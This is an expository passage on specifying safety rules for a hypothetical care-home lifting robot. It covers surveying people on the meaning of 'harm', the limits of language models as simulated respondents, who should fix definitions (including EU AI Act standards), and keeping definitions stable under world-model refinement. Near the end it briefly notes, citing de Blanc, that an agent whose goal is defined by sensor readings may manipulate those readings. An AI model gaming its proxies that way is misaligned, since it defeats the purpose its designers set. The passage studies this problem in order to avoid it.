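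Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, prove that separating N different candidates takes at least log₂ N test cases and at most N − 1. The care home's original 36 specifications would therefore need between 6 and 35. Their software produces the whole set in advance, so a nurse could take it round the home in one visit.

Cunha and Macedo also note that people's verdicts may fit none of the candidate readings, which is useful because it shows that all of them are wrong. But cases A and B alone can't show this, because every possible pair of answers fits one of the four readings. A resident who takes harm to mean pain would then be counted as supporting a reading she does not hold. Case C is included to detect such mismatches.

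The drafters may also face far more candidates than they expect. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that students who tried to formalize "A professor cannot teach colleagues" produced 312 wrong versions with different meanings. Some of these were probably mistakes in logic, but telling all 312 apart would take at least nine cases.

A commercial product from Amazon Web Services already works partly like this. It generates scenarios from a company's formalized policy, and the user marks each one as possible or impossible. A user who rejects a scenario can explain why, for instance that parental leave requires 12 months of employment and the employee has only three. The software then works out which rule changes would exclude that scenario. But it presents scenarios as lists of variable values, which would not suit most residents.

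### How far people share a concept

One respondent would be enough if everybody meant the same thing by a word. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do with 1,799 people in the United States, half of whom judged animals and half politicians. Each participant got one word, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "is a finch more similar to a whale or to a penguin?" They answered every question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

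A statistical model then sorted the people who had judged the same word into groups with similar answers. The model was biased toward a small number of groups and added another only if this explained the answers better than ordinary inconsistency did. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so inconsistency could not explain much. The analysis counted two people as sharing a concept if they were in the same group. The chance that a random pair shared a concept ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

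Participants expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, so even those with rare answers thought they were in the majority. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the analysis found a similar number of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

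Two people can give different answers about whales and penguins and still apply "finch" to exactly the same animals, so these results don't show that people disagree about which birds are finches. This matters because a safety rule depends on which cases a word applies to. Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because random pairs from a large group agree on a two-answer question at least half the time, even if opinion is evenly split. The grouping is better evidence because it doesn't rely on these figures.

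Other evidence suggests that people sometimes predict agreement well. Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *Shades of confusion*, analysed the answers of 485 people who chose colours for words such as "lemon" and "fairness". Participants were fairly accurate about whether others would share their choice. It may be easier to realize that fairness has no obvious colour than that other people think of finches differently. The care home should plan for staff predicting agreement badly, so a nurse who is certain that everyone counts a bruise as harm still needs to ask.

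More recent work measures how much agreement on meaning varies from word to word. Durstewitz and Buehler compared their participants' definitions and found that people agreed least on the broadest word in each family. For example, definitions of "plant" differed more than those of "flower" or "rose". Between 65% and 73% of the variation in distance between pairs of definitions came from individuals who were consistently close to or far from everybody else. A follow-up, *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026), used word associations for 7,619 concepts and found that people share concrete concepts more than abstract ones. This suggests that "harm" and "consent" will cause more disagreement than "person", but the correlation between concreteness and sharedness was only 0.17, too weak to predict the result for any single word.

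### What 30 votes out of 40 can show

Suppose the home describes the original grip and bruise to 40 people, and 30 of them (75%) call the grip harmful. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or about 0.068, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from roughly 62% to 88%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the home can be fairly confident that most people in the population it sampled would call the grip harmful. This counts against the 100 N limit, under which the grip was harmless.

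The home would need to ask about 290 people to estimate the share to within five percentage points, but this assumes a random sample from a much larger population. If the home has only 60 residents and asks 40 chosen at random, the interval shrinks to about 67% to 83%. If it asks all 60, there is no sampling error.

No interval can explain why ten people disagreed. The home needs to find out, because the right response depends on the reason.

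| Reason for the split | How to recognize it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A badly described case | Answers change when the home rewords the description | Rewrite the case and ask again |
| One concept with a fuzzy edge | People agree on clear cases but change their own answers on this one | Set a cut-off on the safe side |
| Two groups with different concepts | People repeat their answers, and the same people disagree on related cases | Keep both readings until somebody with the authority to decide has done so |

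Asking everyone again a week later helps to distinguish one shared but fuzzy concept from two groups with firm, opposing opinions. If all 40 people share a fuzzy concept, and each has a 75% chance of saying "harmful" each time, the chance that a person gives the same answer twice is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so about 25 people would repeat their answer. If instead 30 people firmly say "harmful" and 10 firmly disagree, nearly all 40 would repeat theirs. A single round of questions cannot distinguish these situations, because the chance that two different people agree is about 62.5% in both. The colour study by Murthy and colleagues asked everybody twice for this reason. The week's gap matters because people who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, as Durstewitz and Buehler warn.

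People with firm opinions may share a concept of harm but set different thresholds for it. One resident might count any bruise larger than a coin as harm, and another only a bruise larger than a hand. A series of pictures of bruises would show this, since anyone who counts a small bruise should also count the larger ones. When the concepts themselves differ, some people call a painless bruise harmful but not the painful grip in case C, and others say the opposite. No cut-off for bruise size can fit both groups' answers.

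The home should also allow for slips. If people give the same answer twice 88% of the time, and slips are equally likely on every question, each answer has about a 6% chance of being a slip. The chance of at least one slip in a person's six answers is then about a third. Roy and Huang's program removes a formula after a single contradicting answer, so one slip could permanently eliminate the right formula. With real people, it is safer to drop a reading only when many respondents contradict it.

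### Language models as stand-in respondents

Giving the cases to a language model and telling it to answer as 40 different residents would be cheaper. But Murthy, Ullman and Hu found in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) that alignment training, which adjusts a model to human or AI preferences, tends to make simulated people more alike. They tested five pairs of small open models on the colour associations and Marti's similarity questions. One model in each pair had received more of this training than the other. To create different "people", they increased the randomness of the model's output or began the prompt with a persona that specified age, race, gender, home town and job.

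No model matched human diversity on colours, and only a few without alignment training did so on similarity. People's concepts of politicians vary more than their concepts of animals, but the models mostly failed to reproduce this difference. Personas increased diversity less than irrelevant or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia did. Telling a model that it is an 84-year-old resident may therefore add less variety than giving it irrelevant text, and the variety from irrelevant text does not reflect differences among residents.

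Later evidence points the same way. Durstewitz asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for its first three associations with each of 25 sensitive concepts, and repeated each request 20 times. The concepts covered subjects such as violence, discrimination and mental health. For 22 of them, the model's answers were on average closer to people's answers than people's answers were to one another. But the distances between pairs of people varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between the model's answers. Durstewitz used one model and the same prompt each time, without personas, so a more careful simulation might do better. The models in both studies are also well behind current ones.

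A model whose answers lie near the centre of human opinion can predict well what most people will say and still be useless for estimating how many disagree. If 30 of 40 residents call the bruise harmful, the model might output "harmful" in all 40 runs. That would match the majority view but give no sign that ten residents disagreed. Running it 400 times would give a narrower interval without adding any information about the residents. The home can sensibly use a model to draft the descriptions and look for ambiguous wording, but the verdicts should come from people.

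### How the test can mislead

Disagreement cases are unusual by design, so even if 40% of residents reject a reading's verdict on case C, the reading may not be wrong about 40% of lifts. To estimate how often it is wrong, the home needs a second set of cases, drawn at random from real lifts. Roy and Huang prove that if people's verdicts match the chosen formula on all P random cases, then at 95% confidence the formula is wrong about at most 3/P of such cases, or 5% when P is 60. The bound applies only to the kind of cases that the home sampled. A bound from sixty routine lifts does not cover catching a resident who falls, and a robot that looks for faster grips will produce situations that were rare in the sample.

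People's answers can also depend on how the question is worded. If the robot shoves a wheelchair with a resident in it, people may say yes when asked whether it pushed her and no when asked whether it touched her. The predicate in the formula is Contact, and neither verb translates it neutrally. The home could put each question to half of the respondents and compare the results. Stories about consent need the same check, including those that Sommers used to study deception.

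Descriptions also leave out some of the model's variables. Case D omits whether the resident is capable of making the decision, and most readers will assume that she is. Their verdicts are then not evidence about states in which the capacity flag indicates that she isn't. The home can test for this by adding one omitted variable at a time and seeing whether the answers change. Including every variable from the start would make the descriptions long, and readers might give weight to a detail only because it was mentioned.

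Readers also add their own details. Several might explain their verdict on case C by saying that the resident must have been frightened. The care-home model has no variable for fear, so trying more cases would not help.

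## Who may fix the meaning

Suppose the care home asks its 40 people again a week later and the answers hardly change. Thirty still call the bruising grip harmful and ten still don't. More questions won't settle the disagreement, but the robot has to lift somebody tomorrow, so its software will contain one definition of "harm" or the other. Unless the home arranges something else, whoever writes the code chooses the definition.

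### Three decisions in one condition

An engineer who defines Harmful as "contact force above 100 N" has decided that the rule protects residents' bodies and not their peace of mind. The engineer has also accepted that the robot will bruise some residents at 90 N so that it can refuse fewer lifts, and has judged that a sensor in the gripper detects harm well enough.

Fixing the meaning of a word involves three different kinds of decision. The *purpose* of a word is what a rule uses it to protect, and choosing it is a value judgement. The *line* is where the word stops applying, and moving it trades one kind of error for another. *Recognition* is the technical matter of telling which side of the line a case is on. Better instruments can improve recognition, but they cannot settle value judgements, such as whether fear matters less than a bruise.

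Where to draw the line is partly a value judgement, even though the line is usually a number. By the earlier formula, the best cut-off for "person" depends on how much worse it is to miss a resident than to raise a false alarm. Engineers can measure how often the detector makes each mistake, but how bad each one is remains a judgement. Two people can therefore apply the formula correctly and get different cut-offs. A manufacturer who pays for every needless service call might say that missing a resident is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 0.1. A resident's daughter might say it is 999 times as bad, which gives 0.001.

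Several groups can claim a say, and the strength of each claim depends on the decision.

| Group | Purpose | Line | Recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager who stated the rule | Strong: she knows what she wanted to prevent | Weak: she pays for refused lifts but doesn't get the bruises | Weak |
| Residents and families | Strong: the rule exists to protect residents | Strong: residents suffer from both kinds of error | Partial: only a resident can report her own pain |
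| Nurses and doctors | Advisory | Advisory: they know what each error does to a body | Strong |
| Modellers | No stronger than anyone else's | Advisory: they can calculate how often each error occurs | Strong: they know what the model can express |
| Standards bodies | Weak | Partial: a common minimum for many homes | Strong: one test method for all manufacturers |
| Legislatures and courts | Strong for rights that no home may waive | Strong for legal minimums and for disputes | Weak: they rely on experts |

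The manager's claim to fix the meaning is weaker than it looks, because her intention cannot settle cases she never thought about. Some questions are also outside the home's authority. The law decides who may agree to a lift on behalf of a resident who cannot decide for herself, regardless of how the residents would vote.

### When to defer to experts

The best-known argument for letting experts fix the meaning of a word comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other people who can tell the trees apart. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. Similarly, most people who buy gold rings can't test for gold, but by "gold" they mean the metal that an expert would identify. On this view, an expert's definition makes explicit what ordinary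 people already mean by a word, rather than giving it a new meaning.

The view that experts fix a word's meaning is hard to apply to "harm". Chemists can discover the atomic structure of gold, but doctors can't tell from their medical training whether a painless bruise that upsets a resident has harmed her. A defender of this view can reply that experts need to settle only some of the terms in the definition of "harm".

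A 1979 example from the philosopher Tyler Burge suggests how to find those terms. A patient thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts that he was wrong. If residents would accept this kind of correction about a term, experts may fix its meaning. A resident who takes an age spot for a bruise will probably believe the nurse who corrects her, but few residents would accept being told that a bruise that bothers them did them no harm. The test needs some care where residents depend on staff, since a resident may agree with her nurse only to avoid annoying her.

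### Fair notice to the people who live under the rule

The argument for ordinary usage comes from the legal principle of *fair notice*, that people should be able to tell from a rule's words what it covers. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute defined "motor vehicle" to include any self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails, which fits an aeroplane. The court held that in everyday speech a vehicle is something that moves on land, and that a criminal law should warn people in language they will understand.

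Residents need to be warned if the care home's rule uses a word in a special sense, because they act on the rule's words too, even though it is the robot that has to obey it and software needs no such warning. A resident who reads that the robot must never harm her may agree to be lifted for that reason. If "harmful" means a force above 100 N, the home has misled her.

A more serious difficulty is that people may disagree about what a word means, as they do in the home's survey, or may use it in a way that protects people less than an expert definition would. Most of Sommers's respondents, for instance, thought that someone who agreed because of a lie had still consented. The home can deal with this by treating ordinary usage as a minimum. It may protect residents from more than they would call harm, and it may require more for consent than the public does. If it protects them from less,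 it should say so in the rule itself, where residents will read it. Where people disagree, the minimum should cover any meaning that a substantial group uses.

### Public deliberation and its limits

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system as one whose specification should encode "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally determine by collective deliberation. The argument is that an AI system can endanger people who neither built nor bought it, so its makers should not decide alone how much danger is acceptable. They also mention the *societal risk curve*, which limits how many adverse events of each size may occur in a year. A parliament can debate such a curve without understanding the software.

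A risk curve counts events, however, so someone still has to define an event. In the earlier example with three readings of "harmful", a robot could make twenty times as many lifts under the force reading as under the bruise reading before reaching the same yearly limit. If a public body sets the limit but lets industry define "harmful", industry largely decides how many lifts are allowed.

Deliberation is also slow, and most voters don't live in a care home or bruise easily. These are good reasons not to put every threshold to a national vote, but public authorities can still set minimums that no home may go below and require a fair procedure for deciding the rest.

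The people who decide may also understand a word differently from the people who live with the decision. Durstewitz asks whether judges understand words such as "justice" and "punishment" differently from the population they govern. Durstewitz ran a test on Gemini's word associations that could answer this, but has not run it on judges. The care home could run it on its staff, and if the nurses' concept of harm differed greatly from the residents', that would be a reason not to let nurses choose the purpose alone.

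### What modellers can decide alone

Letting modellers fix the meaning is faster and more consistent. Somebody has to decide how many milliseconds a gap in the force reading must last before it ends a contact, and a home could not finish the work if it held a meeting about every such detail. If one person defines Contact, it will mean the same thing wherever the formula uses it, whereas separate committees for "harm" and "consent" might define it differently.

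The legal scholar Daniel Ho illustrates the appeal of speed with an American state agency, which claimed that its AI system had "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules for benefits and cleared a massive backlog of claims in a month. But if a system infers the rules from data, nobody has chosen them, and it will apply any mistake just as quickly.

A reasonable compromise is to let modellers make any choice that changes no verdicts. Suppose the engineer replays 2,000 recorded lifts. If the verdicts are the same whether a contact ends after a gap of 5 or 50 milliseconds, the engineer can pick either. If reducing how long a yes remains valid from 60 minutes to 30 turns 240 permitted lifts into violations, somebody else should approve the change. The recordings may contain few unusual lifts, so the engineer should also replay the survey cases on which people disagreed.

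### How programmers changed welfare rules

American welfare agencies show what can happen without such a check. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that programmers inevitably alter established rules when they put them into code, and that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review these changes. The public can usually comment on a new regulation before an agency adopts it, but is not consulted about the code. An appeal may not help, because hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right.

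According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers put wrong rules into benefits systems mostly by mistake or inattention rather than in bad faith, and the systems then cut people's benefits without explanation. An article on The Living Library attributes the distortion of the rules to contractors' programmers who had no training in law.

*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes a case from Arkansas, where the state paid Bradley Ledgerwood's parents for 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment of his needs. The state then adopted an algorithmic tool for allocating care and paid for only 32 hours, a cut of 43%, although his condition had not changed. He and his family began to consider a nursing home. In effect, the state changed how much care it judged the same needs to deserve, even though replacing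 a nurse's assessment with a tool looks like a purely technical change in how needs are recognized.

The care home is more exposed than a welfare agency in one respect. A welfare agency's rules also exist in a statute or regulation, so Citron can say that programmers altered a rule, and anyone with access to the code could compare the two versions. No such text defines "harmful" for the care home, so if the engineer enters 100 N, that figure becomes the rule and there is nothing to check it against.

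American courts decide how much procedure people are owed partly by weighing its costs against its benefits. Citron objects that this method works badly for software, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over all the wrong decisions that a correction prevents. If the care home lifts each of its 60 residents eight times a day, a bad threshold that misjudges one lift in 200 would misjudge 2.4 of the 480 daily lifts, or 876 a year. A week's audit of the software would seem justified to prevent that many errors, though not to prevent a single bruise.

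Citron's remedy is an "inquisitorial" form of quality control, in which officials examine the system themselves instead of relying on injured people to prove it wrong. This suits a care home, where many residents are too frail or too polite to complain.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Union has given standards committees a much larger version of this task. Its AI Act sets out duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, in general terms and leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, as other EU product laws have done since 1985. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers. The standard can therefore settle in practice what the Act's general words require.

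Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, for this work in 2021. The European Commission described the committee's membership in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and seven Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, so these groups have some influence. However, slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026) list all four as observers in technical committees. They can comment on drafts, but only the members of CEN and CENELEC have a formal vote.

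EN 18286, the first standard for the EU AI Act, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In July, CEN-CENELEC described the standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging as part of a broader programme still to come. A quality management standard can make a robot manufacturer document carefully how it defined harm, but it doesn't supply the definition.

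Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that companies now have until 2 December 2027 to bring the main group of high-risk systems into compliance, 16 months later than planned.

The committee could not use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. The Commission rejected it, partly because its concept of "risk" differed fundamentally from the Act's. A company could have followed the standard perfectly while managing something other than what the Act calls "risk".

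Critics object mainly to who makes the decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public can see neither the minutes nor the experts' affiliations. The European Commission answered that more than half of the experts in a committee questionnaire were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. This is weak evidence, because some independents may be consultants with clients in industry. The critics want consultants to name their clients for this reason. Outsiders cannot check either side's claim, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's membership list doesn't show who employs the experts.

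The Commission also argued that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. This is a good reason to involve those companies in working out how a system can recognize harm, for example, since they know what can be measured, but a weak reason to let them decide what counts as harm, because a company that pays for false alarms has an interest in that decision.

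Another problem is that nobody openly takes responsibility for the value judgements. The Commission's checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but also to avoid interpreting the law's requirements. It is hard to see how a committee could turn a general duty into a precise test without interpreting it. The Commission checks that the result complies with the law, but says it may not interfere with the technical content.

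The process has also become faster. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed that a draft could be published after a favourable public enquiry without a separate formal vote, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This helps companies waiting for standards, but it removes one of the chances unions and consumer groups have to comment.

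The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but urged more transparency. The European Parliament and national governments can also object formally to a standard after the Commission has cited it. A care-home resident can comment only during the public enquiry, and only if she knows it is happening.

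### An allocation for the care home

The home can do better than this on a small scale, because the people affected live there. In a hypothetical arrangement, residents elect a council, and independent advocates speak for those who cannot take part.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The manager, after the survey | The residents' council | "Harmful" covers pain and fear as well as injury |
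| Line | A nurse and an engineer, who state how many errors to expect at each setting | The residents' council, within legal minimums | A yes lasts 30 minutes |
| Recognition | The engineer | A nurse and an engineer who doesn't work for the manufacturer | A nurse checks the resident's skin within 24 hours |

The council should vote on described incidents and not on formulas, since the participants in Siu's study approved many formulas that were wrong.

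A robot that lifts care-home residents can store a separate grip setting for each one, so the ten who don't mind a bruise and the thirty who do can each have the grip they prefer. A vote is necessary only where one resident's choice affects the others. With stricter settings, for example, the robot refuses more lifts, and the nurses who do those lifts have less time for everybody else.

The home keeps a page for each word that anyone can read. It contains the approved condition in plain English and in formal terms, the readings the council rejected and why, the number of votes on each side, and the test cases with their verdicts. It also lists the version of the world model, because the approval covers only that version.

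A resident can contest a verdict in one ordinary sentence and need not know which predicate she is disputing. Suppose the home recorded the 9:40 grip as harmless because staff estimated that a nurse's lift would have bruised her too. If she says that nurses have lifted her for years without leaving a mark, she is disputing a fact, and a nurse from outside the home checks her claim against the records. If she says that a bruise is harm whoever causes it, she is disputing the purpose of the word, and her complaint goes to the council. Whoever hears her complaint must not have proposed the reading of "harm", must not assume that the robot's log is right, and must give her written reasons within 14 days. She can still go to the regulator or to court. A nurse also checks 20 randomly chosen lifts each month to find mistakes that nobody has complained about.

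The home also needs a rule for those 14 days. In the debate about automated benefits, The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* argues that people should keep their benefits until somebody has heard their appeal. Similarly, the resident still gets out of bed while the home decides. The robot applies whichever disputed reading protects her most, and a nurse does any lift that this reading rules out. The robot may still catch her if she starts to slide out of her chair. At eight ten-minute lifts a day, the nurse's work could take about 19 hours over the 14 days, which gives the home a reason to decide promptly. The restriction covers only the resident who complained, because otherwise a single claim that every touch is harmful would leave all 60 residents waiting for a nurse.

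## Keeping the mapping stable when the world model is refined

The residents' council approved the care home's definitions for one version of the world model, which engineers will eventually replace. The engineers may add a sensor that measures how fragile a resident's skin is, or switch to a learned model whose variables nobody chose. The rule will still contain the words "person", "harm" and "consent", but the conditions that define them refer to variables that may have changed or disappeared. Replacing a model with one that makes finer distinctions is called *refinement*.

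### When every new state belongs to an old one

In the easiest case, each state of the new model belongs to exactly one state of the old model. The function h that sends each new state to its old state is an *abstraction map*. Suppose the old model recorded tissue state as none, red, bruise or open, and the new one also records a bruise's width in millimetres. Then h ignores the width and sends every bruise to "bruise". A predicate carries over by composition, which means applying h and looking up the old label:

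> Harmful_new(s) = Harmful_old(h(s))

If "harmful" meant a bruise or an open wound, it still applies to both a 4 mm bruise and a 90 mm bruise after the refinement.

A proof needs more than this to carry over. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, give the condition. The old model is a *sound abstraction* of the new one if

- every possible starting state of the new model maps to a possible starting state of the old model, and
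- whenever the new model can move from s to s′, the old model can move from h(s) to h(s′).

The old model must allow every move that the new one allows, though it may also allow moves that the new one rules out. If the labels also carry over by composition, every property proved about *all* paths through the old model still holds in the new one. This is because applying h to each state of a path through the new model gives a path through the old model with the same labels. No path through the old model violates the property, so no path through the new model does either. The care home's rule begins with "always", so it is a property of this kind.

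Properties that require *some* path to exist may stop holding when the model is refined. Suppose the old model has a state "gripping", from which the robot can set the resident down. The new model splits this state into gripping with both pads and gripping with one, and with one pad she always slips. "The robot can set her down from any grip" was true in the old model and is false in the new one, even though the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one.

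A violation in the old model may also be a false alarm. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into "go", the coarse model can stay in "go" forever, because it doesn't distinguish green from yellow. The rule "the light always turns red again" therefore fails in the coarse model but holds for the actual light. Their software removes a false alarm by splitting a merged state and checking again. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, it refined the model three times and found a subtle error.

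Refining a model sometimes shows that the old one was unsound. If the new model has a move from a 90 N grip to a bruise and the old one had none, any proof that relied on the old model no longer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their definition of a guaranteed-safe system, which requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Software can search for moves in the new model that have no counterpart in the old one before anyone discusses what a word means.

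Models with probabilities rarely match exactly. As Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, point out, even an infinitesimal change in one probability can destroy an exact equivalence between two states. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, use a looser relation. Roughly, two states are ε-close if they have the same labels and each can match the other's next move, up to a difference of ε in probability. Bian and Abate prove that the probabilities of any property over the next k steps then differ by at most

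> 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If each of the home's 480 daily lifts is one step and ε is 0.0001, the difference is at most 4.7 percentage points after a day but could reach 76 after 30 days. If the robot had been proved to violate the rule on at most 1% of days, that bound would rise to 5.7%. With no time limit, the bound is useless, because a state that never leads to a fall is ε-close to one that leads to a fall with probability ε at every step, and from the second state somebody is certain to fall eventually.

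### When a word fits only part of an old state

Composition gives wrong answers when the word applies to only some of the new states within an old state. Suppose the home had kept its simplest reading of "harmful", a contact force above 100 N, which made all contact under 100 N a single harmless state. A new skin sensor splits that state, and the home asks 40 people about each part. All the numbers are invented.

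| New state | Lifts a day | People who call the contact harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sturdy skin, under 40 N | 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Sturdy skin, 40 to 100 N | 240 | 3 of 40 |
| Fragile skin, under 40 N | 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Fragile skin, 40 to 100 N | 80 | 34 of 40 |

Clarke and colleagues say that a formula *respects* an abstraction map if it has the same truth value in all the new states that map to the same old state. "Harmful" does not respect this map. The grip at 9:40 belongs in the last row because the resident bruises easily and the force was 90 N.

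The home could keep the old label, label the whole state harmful until somebody reviews it, or ask people about the new states, as it did here. The comparison of these options assumes that one lift in ten lacks valid consent in every row, and that a nurse needs ten minutes for each lift the rule forbids the robot to do.

| Treatment | Harmful lifts a day that the robot does without consent | Nurses' extra work a day |
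| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the label "harmless" | 8 | none |
| Label the whole state harmful | 0 | 48 lifts, or 8 hours |
| Ask again and relabel | 0 | 8 lifts, or 80 minutes |

If the home keeps the old label, every existing proof still goes through, but the verifier would continue to certify the robot while it bruised eight people a day without their consent, and the 9:40 grip would still be labelled harmless. Labelling everything harmful is safe in the rule's sense, but it gives nurses 48 lifts, 40 of which would have been harmless. Asking again gives the best result, but the answers take time to collect. If the survey takes a week, the home should label everything harmful for that week, which would take 56 hours of nurses' time.

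Godefroid and Jagadeesan's *Automatic Abstraction Using Generalized Model Checking* describes a logic that suits the waiting period. A predicate's verdict in a coarse state is "true" if the predicate is true in all the finer states it stands for, "false" if it is false in all of them, and "unknown" otherwise. Later refinement never changes a true or false verdict, but resolving an unknown one requires a finer model. In this logic, a statement whose parts are joined by "and" is false if any part is false. Since a violation requires a lack of consent, a lift with valid consent complies whatever "harmful" turns out to mean. Only the 48 daily lifts without consent have an unknown verdict.

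The logic can label a statement unknown even when it must be true. If Harmful is unknown, for example, then so is "harmful or not harmful". Godefroid and Jagadeesan offer a check that considers every way of filling in the unknowns, but its running time can grow with the square of the model's size.

When the home asks again, it also has to choose what to ask about. Ten new yes-or-no variables can split each old state into 1,024 parts, and most of these distinctions, such as the colour of the resident's cardigan, make no difference to anyone. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against replacing several variables with their sum if different combinations with the same sum lead to different outcomes. For example, the old variable "contact force" may have been the total for the gripper's two pads. A force of 45 N on each pad gives the same total as 90 N on one pad,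 but the single pad is more likely to leave a bruise. The home should therefore ask first about splits whose parts lead to different marks, ratings or complaints.

This test misses distinctions that matter but don't change what happens next. A resident who agreed freely and one who agreed because she was afraid of annoying the staff might be lifted in the same way and give the same ratings. The home should include a few splits of this kind in its questions, even when the model predicts the same outcome for both parts.

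### Definitions that rely on causes

A definition of harm that depends on what caused an injury can give a different result when engineers add a variable to the model, even if they keep all the old relations unchanged. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, discusses a story in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model has variables only for who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws play the same role, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Once the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw no longer counts.

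Halpern proves that such changes can continue indefinitely by constructing an endless series of models in which an event alternates between being a cause and not being one. Each model adds one variable and preserves all the relations in the model before it. The construction adds a variable that has no effect unless it takes an unusual value, then another variable that cancels that effect. Halpern also proves that this endless alternation cannot happen if the definition ignores scenarios less normal than what really happened, and departures from the new variables' equations count as abnormal. Under those assumptions, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause, but not the reverse.

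The theorem concerns a definition of causation that lets us set other variables to values they never had. The definition of harm with a default utility holds them only at their actual values, so Halpern's construction does not apply to it directly. But adding one variable can change that definition's ordinary verdict too, as the earlier pressure sore example showed.

The home's own binding compares the resident's condition with what would have followed a nurse's lift, and doesn't test for causes. But "a nurse lifts her" can also split in a finer model, where the nurse might use a slide sheet, which leaves no mark, or take hold of the forearms, which leaves a bruise. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, explain when a coarse intervention makes sense. One way to get a coarse result is to carry out the intervention in the fine model and map the outcome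 up. The other is to map the intervention up and carry it out in the coarse model. In an exact abstraction, the two results always agree. Here they can't, because the coarse model predicts one outcome for both kinds of lift. The home has to specify which kind of nurse's lift it means, and since that choice decides whether the 9:40 grip was harmful, an engineer shouldn't make it alone.

### When nobody supplies a map

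An abstraction map from the new model to the old one may not exist. The new model may lack some of the old one's distinctions even if it predicts better. As Kim notes in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), good prediction doesn't require every distinction that matters for choosing actions. A learned model might forecast the resident's movements very well from video but have no variable for what she agreed to. If one new state covers both "she said yes" and "she said no", no function can map it to the right old state in both cases.

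*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies an agent whose world model changes. An *ontology* is the set of states and objects in the agent's model, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal is no longer well defined. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it can't tell which states satisfy its goal.

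De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two models that best preserves their predictions. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since readings keep the same format in every model. De Blanc rejects this option because the readings are only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designers want, and the agent may manipulate them.

To compare predictions, de Blanc uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If P is the true distribution over outcomes and Q is an approximation to it, the divergence is

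> D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂(P(i)/Q(i)), summed over the outcomes i.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as the approximation Q gets worse. Suppose a lift leaves a mark with probability 0.5 but Q gives this a probability of 0.1. The divergence is then 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9), or about 0.74 bits. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

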